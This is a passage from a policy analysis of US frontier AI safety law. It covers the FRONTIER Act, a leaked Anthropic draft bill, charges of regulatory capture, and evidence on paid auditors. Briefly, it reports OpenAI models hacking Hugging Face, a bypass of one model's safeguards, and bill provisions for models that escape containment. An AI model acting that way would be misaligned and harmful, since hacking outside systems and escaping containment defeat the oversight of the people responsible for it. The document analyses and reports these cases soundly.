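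Governor Maura Healey could also object. She left AI safeguards out of her original proposal for the economic development bill, and she hopes to attract AI companies to the state. In September she called for federal regulation of AI, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). She may still sign a state law while she waits for federal rules.

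If the provision fails, OpenAI's letters will be only one possible reason. House negotiators may not want a major AI law in an economic development bill, or legislators may run out of time to pass the whole bill.

### Two federal bills

By the summer of 2026, the main threat to the state laws was that Congress might replace state duties with federal ones, rather than impose the bare moratorium it had considered earlier.

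The change happened in large part because the bill needed Democratic votes. LawAI recounts that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. In return for her support, she required a serious safety bill. They released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

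The act would require developers to publish safety frameworks, file transparency reports before releasing models and report serious incidents. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases also praised its independent oversight and emergency powers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also each published a proposal for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered preemption in far more detail than the testing methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the rest of its plan depended on. We would expect this from a company whose priority is to stop states from setting stricter rules than federal law.

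Eight days later, Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which called for a testing system modelled on aviation safety. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, who had often treated the company as an ally, were dismayed. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, based mainly on Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

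| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and licensing requirements | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Gives the government emergency powers | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Overrides state frontier AI laws, but not child safety and some other laws | Much the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
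| Later revision | Licensing leaves a regulator some room to raise standards | Commerce may never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and with provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research.

### What critics objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would have forbidden fees that depended on the result and required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. But even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to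 be lenient.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by showing a court a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The court would have decided every question itself, without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

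Hashim's objection to the draft's rigidity matters most for the states. Both bills would limit how strict state frontier laws could be. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator could demand more of evaluators as models became more capable. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have raised the limit, and Congress had taken years to pass anything. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, argued that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

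Stanciuc reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and third-party evaluation, which are the main duties in the laws Anthropic had endorsed. In August Anthropic was urging Massachusetts to require independent evaluations, but the draft it was circulating by October would apparently have overridden any such requirement.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an unpredictable government. The administration had used export controls that summer to make Anthropic disable two models, so the company had reason to want a judge involved. A company can want both protection from arbitrary orders and safety rules, but the same protection would be available to a developer with a dangerous model.

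### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the Advanced AI Framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

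Cimino wrote that Anthropic's position since 2024 had been that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He still favoured common federal rules for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. The revised text would therefore have kept states from exceeding the federal rules on some of the duties in SB 53, while leaving them free to legislate on other subjects.

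He defended the courts' role as a safeguard against abuse and compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also objected that a text sent to Congress sets expectations for the negotiation, even if its sender privately hopes for more.

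Amodei went further in his December reply on X and accepted responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself because the company was not yet making a serious effort to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress, as he had with SB 1047.

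He then committed Anthropic to supporting five measures from his November essay: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and limits on the pace of development when safety requires them. Federal law, he wrote, should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or ask for changes to them, depending on how well they matched these ideas.

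Amodei had not read the draft, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's settled policy, but it is still good evidence of what the company's lobbyists thought Anthropic could accept. His new position is a change from June 2025, when he was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. If he means it, Anthropic can't support the FRONTIER Act without asking for changes, because the act would also override state frontier laws.

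Amodei continued to defend the use of courts. He argued that an agency that can block any model it likes never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving models too easily, while an agency that must justify itself to a judge will be more careful and, in practice, often stricter. This is a good argument for letting courts review the government's decisions, but it doesn't show that the government should have to go to court before acting. The Senate negotiators' plan, as Stan describes it, would let the government block a model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Officials would still have to justify themselves to a judge, but the model would not necessarily stay on the market in the meantime.

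*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November essay was received coolly outside Anthropic. Anthropic therefore risks less by making the commitment for now, since Congress is unlikely to pass all five measures soon. The commitment will be easier to judge when Anthropic has to choose between a bill with a ceiling and no federal bill.

### Has anyone yet resisted a repeal?

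No developer has yet faced a proposal to repeal a safety law it was already following without offering anything in return. The moratorium came before the laws, the executive order could not repeal them, and the federal bills of 2026 offered something in exchange. The utilities that defended the mercury limits had a clearer choice, because they would have received nothing for losing the limits.

Anthropic has the best record of defending minimum safety rules, but past spending on compliance can't explain how that record began. When it opposed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, no state had a frontier AI law for it to comply with. Its opposition must have come from its views, concern for its reputation or hopes for future rules.

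OpenAI's record looks more like policy feedback. In March 2025, before the laws existed, it asked the federal government to override the states. By 2026 three states had passed similar laws, and OpenAI was recommending the strictest of them as a model. But OpenAI may have turned to the states only because Congress kept failing to act. The detailed preemption plan it published in June suggests it would still trade the state laws for a single federal one.

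Google has had to comply with SB 53 for as long as Anthropic and OpenAI have, and Meta probably has too. Yet Google opposed the stricter rules in Massachusetts, and Meta spent heavily to elect politicians friendly to the industry. This suggests that complying with a law isn't enough to make a company defend it. One reason may be that compliance has cost Google and Meta so little that they have almost no investment to protect.

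The laws are also new. Developers have followed California's law for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Until the Illinois audits begin, few auditors will have jobs that depend on these laws, and few departments inside the companies will exist because of them.

The state laws have survived so far mainly because preemption could not get through the Senate. Democratic control of Congress will probably make it even less likely that a federal bill will override them without replacing them in the next two years. Developers are more likely to face a bill that is stricter than the state laws in some ways and overrides them in others. Their response will show more about the limits they want on regulation than about the minimum rules they would defend.

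## Is company support for safety rules regulatory capture?

Anthropic has done more than any other developer to defend minimum safety rules, and critics say it does so to hold back competitors. On 14 October 2025, about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's AI adviser. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

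Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Clark called the accusation "perplexing". A week later Amodei published a statement about Anthropic's work with the administration. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

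The argument resumed in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied it, and Amodei defended the company's approach to regulation in a post on X. Sacks replied that a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He wrote that models would wait for testing and approval, while Chinese developers would face no such delay.

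### What the critics fear

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a more careful argument than Sacks. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that a company may share their concerns. But it expects the same result as if the industry had lobbied alone, because the advocates (Yandle's "Baptists") make costly rules respectable and the incumbents (his "bootleggers") help shape them.

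R Street expects incumbents to have an advantage in that process. Legislators know little about how AI systems work, so they rely on developers when they write definitions. Those definitions can shift the cost of a rule onto companies that nobody consulted. Large developers have already paid to set up their lobbying operations, while companies that do not exist yet can't lobby.

Incumbents also have a reason to want protection from competition. R Street reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

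These are good reasons to expect attempts at capture, but R Street doesn't identify a clause in any AI law that an incumbent obtained and that burdens a smaller rival. The definitions in the state laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The fierce competition R Street describes also suggests that any attempts by incumbents to shut out their rivals haven't succeeded.

Some people have a more specific fear, that safety rules will end open-weight models at the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards that frontier AI governance might encourage, such as monitoring how people use a model and making its restrictions hard to bypass. Open-weight developers cannot guarantee many of these safeguards, so a legislature that required all of them could end open-weight models at the frontier even if it had good reasons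 for each requirement.

Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, though he expected this could change. He was not accusing anyone of capture, but Sacks linked the debate over open models to capture in 2026, when he wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks considered it too powerful to centralise. The low cost of complying with the state laws does not answer this fear of centralisation, but the fear concerns rules that states have not passed.

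### How good are Anthropic's replies?

Amodei wrote in his August post that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He also wanted rules to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

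The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic is harming start-ups, but not to the suspicion that it wants to burden competitors of its own size, since the state laws also apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic has to obey the rules too, but that is only weak evidence against this suspicion. Philip Morris had to obey the tobacco law it asked for, and a company that raises its rivals' costs often accepts a smaller cost itself.

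A better reply to Sacks is that OpenAI and Google can comply with the state laws as easily as Anthropic can. His theory requires rules that only Anthropic can follow.

The accusation that Anthropic is fear-mongering has also become harder to sustain, because a competitor has reported serious problems with its own products. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI also rated its unreleased Astra model a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Anthropic may still exaggerate particular dangers.

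The accusers also have financial interests. Sacks and Baker are both investors. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm has since helped fund the campaign to replace state AI laws. Having a financial interest does not make Andreessen Horowitz's accusations or Anthropic's warnings false.

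Kahn rejects the idea that safety regulation must destroy competition. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and losing a few of them would reduce competition more than losing a few restaurants would. The queue Sacks describes would be a real drawback of licensing, but none of the state laws creates such a queue.

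### Capture through weak rules

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this "corrosive capture". It happens when organised firms make a rule or its enforcement less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss consider it the more common worry of recent decades.

One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that certain state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Most of the AI industry has also wanted the federal government to override state laws, though mainly through Congress. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have more say over it.

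Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out which kind of capture worried them. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. In each interview, they presented a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table shows the most common answers.

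| Channel of influence | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Framing the debate, for example as an arms race with China that regulation would lose |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, social events and lobbying, including through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres and offering academics computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only good examples |
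| Status | 7 | Presenting the engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the news coverage that shapes policy |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers to entry because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That explanation is out of date, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to figures Kahn cites. An economist at a think tank said that such barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars, and this argument still holds.

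A former congressional staffer described a motive closer to the one Sacks suspects. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this description. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

The interviews show what informed outsiders believed before any state had passed a frontier safety law. They do not measure how much any channel changed policy, and most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

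In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, disregarding existing laws and hyping what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Most often, companies were shaping public debate or evading laws, such as those on competition, privacy and copyright. About half the articles contained an argument that served to justify such conduct, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

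Almost all the recurring arguments favoured less regulation, later regulation or self-regulation, which supports the view that the industry mostly pushes for weaker rules. But the results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a researchers' discussion forum and in 3 percent of the 75 from Reuters. The Reuters articles date from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, before the fight over SB 53.

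The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. A company can lobby or hype its products without changing any policy.

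### What would count as proof?

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. The incumbents in the entry example did the same for the same reason. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the limit might have survived because of public support, inertia, or an American political system that makes any policy hard to change.

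They propose that anyone who claims capture should:

1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a company's motive nor its benefit from a rule is enough to show regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding standard may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, is the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the proof that the industry caused the policy "elusive".

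They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse, but the public is still better off than without it. Proof that companies captured a rule is therefore not always a reason to repeal it.

### Testing SB 53 and the moratorium

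On a simple account, a safety law serves the public interest if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose the state laws cost eight large developers $10 million a year each, the deliberately high figure used earlier, or $80 million in total. Leaving aside any loss of competition, the laws would pass this test if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points, or of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than 0.08 points. Evidence could also show that the laws fail the test, for example if developers behave no more safely because of them.

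The evidence does not support the charge that SB 53 is a barrier to competitors. The law gives small developers few duties, and there is no sign that it has kept anyone out of the market. There is also little evidence that industry shaped the law. Anthropic endorsed the bill publicly only three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Anthropic may have influenced the text privately before then, but a critic would still have to show how that influence harmed the public.

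The charge that companies weakened California's rules is stronger. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 left out the earlier bill's requirements for audits and for the ability to shut a model down. Policy moved in the direction that most of the industry wanted and had openly worked for.

It is less clear that policy moved away from the public interest. Newsom may have judged for himself that SB 1047 was a bad bill, and transparency rules may suit a fast-changing technology better than stricter ones. If the duties missing from SB 53 would have prevented more harm than they cost, and if lobbying helped to remove them, SB 53 is a case of weak capture, though it would still be better than no law.

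The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the simplest federal proposal to test for regulatory capture, because it would have blocked those laws without replacing them. Industry action is also easy to document. OpenAI had asked for a federal override of state laws, and several larger companies had lobbied for the moratorium itself.

Whether the moratorium was against the public interest depends partly on how one measures that interest. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to do so, by calculating economic costs and benefits or by looking at the repeated decisions of elected representatives. No state had a frontier safety law in June 2025, so nobody could yet calculate what such laws would cost or prevent. Elected representatives were divided at first, but the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously.

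The moratorium was at most an attempt at capture, because Congress never adopted it and so the companies could not have caused a change in policy. The same is true of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, although in that case the company's involvement needs no proof.

### How an honest regulator can favour large companies

If Congress created the agency that Sacks fears, and five years later the largest developers were getting the quickest approvals, that would not prove that they had arranged it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a mathematical model. Stigler would probably have concluded that they had, because he advised economists to work out a law's true purpose from its effects.

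His model is based on the approval of new medicines. The regulator doesn't care which company profits. It wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, but it also feels pressure from patients who need treatment. It cannot easily reverse an approval, so it studies trial results before deciding. The harm it has observed by time t is:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the product's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. Waiting longer gives the regulator a better estimate of μ but delays patients' access to the product. The regulator approves the product once the estimate falls below a threshold, which it sets lower when the estimate is less certain.

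A company that has submitted many products has an advantage because the regulator already knows something about how safe its products tend to be, and so can decide sooner. Carpenter finds that this can help even a company with a worse safety record than average, provided the regulator would approve the product fairly early in its review.

Companies that enter a market first have another advantage. If L patients have a disease and each drug cures a fraction γ of those who still have it, the number that the Nth drug can cure is:

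L × γ_N × (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_(N−1))

Suppose there are 100,000 patients and the first drug cures half of them. A second drug cures 60 percent of patients, but only 50,000 people still need it, so it will cure 30,000. The regulator faces less pressure to approve it quickly than it did with the first drug. Large companies often enter markets first because they have more capital. They can also survive a delay that would ruin a start-up with a single product.

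Carpenter suggests ways to distinguish these effects from capture. If familiarity explains why large companies get faster approvals, most of their advantage should disappear when researchers compare companies that have submitted the same number of products. The advantage of entering early should depend on how well patients have organised, whereas under capture theory we would look at how well the companies have organised.

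Under a licensing system, officials who had already examined several of Anthropic's models would probably need less time for the next one than for a newcomer's first. If the newcomer's model did much the same things as models already on sale, few customers would press for a quick decision. Sacks could therefore be right that licensing would favour Anthropic, even if Anthropic had never sought an advantage and had no influence over the regulator. The state AI laws give established developers little of either advantage, because developers do not need approval to release a model.

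The cause of a newcomer's longer wait affects the remedy as well as the blame. If the regulator was slower because it didn't know the company, stricter lobbying rules would not shorten the wait, but extra staff for first-time applicants might.

Singla's finding that costly regulation helps large establishments and hurts small ones is good evidence of how regulation affects competition, but it does not show that large companies arranged the result. Conversely, Philip Morris may have wanted the monopoly that its critics predicted, even though it did not gain one.

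### Does motive matter if the rule is good?

R Street argues that the advocates' sincerity makes no difference to the outcome. If so, the companies' insincerity makes no difference either, and a useful rule is no worse for having greedy supporters. Carpenter and Moss accept this implication. By their definitions, a rule that exists entirely to serve an industry could still leave the public better off than it would be without the rule.

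In May 2023, just after Altman asked Congress for licensing, The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* argued that the industry's demand may be the worst reason to regulate AI. It is a poor reason, because companies have often asked for rules that protected them. But a request from industry isn't evidence that a rule is bad, so legislators still have to work out what the rule would do.

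The theory of bootleggers and Baptists can also explain too much. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". A safety rule for AI will always benefit someone, whether auditors, insurers or the best-prepared developers, and so will having no rule. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the view that powerful incumbents inevitably obtain barriers to entry and always defeat the public interest.

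A more useful question is where a company's gain comes from. Yandle's bootleggers profit because the law fails to stop people buying alcohol on Sundays. A developer that gains because its rivals must follow safety frameworks is profiting from a law that works as the law's advocates intended. But if the developer gains because the law requires a test that only that developer can pass, and the test makes nobody safer, the developer profits at the public's expense.

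A company's motive matters most while legislators are still writing a rule, because they depend on companies for information. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study recalled a congressional hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. The witnesses gave legislators useful expertise mixed with claims that suited their employer. Legislators could not sensibly ignore them, but knowing what the company wanted would help legislators decide which claims to check.

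The parts of an AI bill to check for capture include the coverage thresholds, the choice of evaluators and any requirement that an open-weight developer could not meet. The provision that let Mattel test its own toys shows why such details matter, even in a law that probably made children safer.

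## What would make developers' support last, and at what price?

Developers' support could protect AI safety rules for a decade only if developers still stood to lose something from a repeal and still had the influence to prevent one. That is more likely if developers have invested heavily in complying, the rules burden their rivals, the same companies keep leading the market, and lawmakers listen to those companies. None of these conditions clearly holds today, and some would be bad for the public if they did.

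### How secure is the support?

A company has a reason to defend a rule if it has made a large investment that would lose much of its value after a repeal. The power companies' mercury filters may have met both conditions. A developer's safety tests would stay useful after a repeal, and its published framework cost little. Outside checks would require more specialised spending, such as keeping records for auditors and hiring staff to answer evaluators' questions. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and even evaluators who worked inside a company all year would cost very little compared with its revenue.

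The state laws hardly burden rivals either. The federal FRONTIER Act would cover some challengers that those laws mostly exempt. The act's audit duty would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A well-funded start-up could meet both thresholds long before its revenue reached $500 million. But a company that has spent $1 billion can afford an audit, so its larger competitors would gain little from the requirement.

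The leading companies change quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

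So far this turnover has helped the rules, because the developer that has defended them most now earns more than its main rival. But a company that can grow 65-fold in 19 months can also lose its lead, and nobody knows whether the leader in 2036 will want these laws. Stable leaders would make support more predictable, but customers would probably be worse off because competition would be weaker.

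Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, how much money it has and how much the public sympathises with it. Frontier developers have plenty of money but few employees for their size, many of them around San Francisco. Their record with lawmakers is mixed. Most of the industry wanted the 2025 moratorium and lost 99 to 1, but Illinois legislators changed their bill at Anthropic's request. Developers may have more influence over a law's wording than over whether it passes.

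### When AI does the compliance work

AI may remove much of the cost of compliance. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will do paperwork such as risk summaries and technical documentation for almost nothing, and that cheap consultancies will bring the savings to start-ups. His prediction excludes the cost of changing a product or a company's behaviour. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists safety tests and letters to regulators as other tasks that AI could take over. It also gives examples of costs that would remain, such as the cost of a mandatory six-month wait before distributing a model's weights.

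If AI makes compliance cheap enough for newcomers to enter, an incumbent loses its competitive reason to defend the rule. But opponents also lose an argument against it. Few companies would bother to fight a rule that costs almost nothing to follow, so cheap compliance might protect the rule better than an incumbent would.

The remaining costs would come mostly from delays, limits on how developers design their models, and work that people must do themselves. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals would have to ask for rules that impose these. The waiting periods Amodei proposes are one example, though his reason is safety and they would slow Anthropic too.

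### When the government turns on a supporter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

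An administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A source told Axios that an agreed severity scale for such bypasses might have prevented the dispute (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

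OpenAI had a milder experience the same month. It first offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A White House official later denied that OpenAI had needed permission for the wider release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

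Jon Decker argues in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026) that Anthropic brought this on itself and the industry by begging for government intervention. But the government used export powers it already had, and could have used them even if Anthropic had never endorsed a safety law. Anthropic's public warnings may still have made officials more willing to act.

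Anthropic continued to support regulation. In its June statement it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process. By October it was circulating a draft bill that required officials to persuade a court before blocking a model. The dispute may have changed the kind of rules Anthropic wanted more than its support for regulation.

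The FRONTIER Act would give developers some protection against orders restricting their models. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify any order at a hearing if the developer requested one. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. But an administration could cite a different danger, so a developer that supported the act could still face another order like the one in June.

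### When rivals are out of reach

If developers that follow the rules lose customers to Chinese open-weight models, they can ask legislators to relax the rules or to restrict the competitors. Decker writes that Anthropic has already proposed measures that would in effect stop Americans from using Chinese AI products. He is hostile to Anthropic, and the company's stated concern is the theft of intellectual property. Still, American developers would gain much more from defending such a ban than from defending the state laws, and their customers would have fewer models to choose from.

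### Callander's race

Callander, an economist at Stanford's business school, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers don't know at first which rules would be best, and they learn mainly by seeing what happens when people use the technology. But wider use also makes the industry larger, which gives it more power to block regulation. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop them. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

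Companies also use politics against each other. Those that succeed first in the market gain political power first. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Later companies expect this, so they copy the leaders' approach and leave possibly better ones untried. An industry can also settle on its first technology because companies have improved it through practice, which has some benefit, but Callander sees none when the cause is lobbying.

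He makes his argument in a short essay without a formal model or data, and AI's history so far supports only part of it. The industry's political spending has grown quickly, as he expected. But OpenAI's early lead in the market and Washington did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it in sales.

The state laws also give an early leader little opportunity to gain an advantage over rivals, because each developer can choose its own methods. If legislators replace that freedom with common technical standards, established developers will have reason to lobby over what the standards require.

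### How a company can preserve a rule and freeze it

Suppose a standard required developers to monitor how customers use their models. This would suit companies that sell access to closed models. A newcomer might make its model safe by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data and still fail the standard. An established developer would then have reason to oppose both repealing the standard and amending it to accept the newcomer's method.

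The entry example shows how the incumbent, which has already spent 20 preparing for the rule, would rank the legislature's choices in the second period.

| What the legislature does | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|
| Leaves the rule unchanged | 15 |
| Makes it stricter, which costs the incumbent 4 more | 11 |
| Repeals it, and the newcomer enters | 9 |
| Accepts a cheaper method of complying, and the newcomer enters | 8 |

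The incumbent prefers the unchanged rule to every alternative, so it lobbies against improving the rule as well as against repealing it. If the stricter version cost more than 6, the incumbent would prefer no rule to the stricter one.

Rural electric cooperatives took this position on the mercury limits, and OpenAI took it on the Illinois audit. Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft bill would prevent stronger regulation at a time when Congress seems open to it. A rule that stayed fixed would lose value faster in AI than in most industries, because a threshold or test that suits today's models may miss the dangers of models released two years later.

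### Evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose or pay

Developers would choose their own outside evaluators or auditors under both the Massachusetts proposal and the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would also let a developer pay its compliance auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for industrial pollution. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, whom the state certified every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost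 to take the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and tested an alternative on a random half. Each plant in that half got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. They became 80 percent less likely to report false compliance, and the plants cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked in both groups were more honest under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

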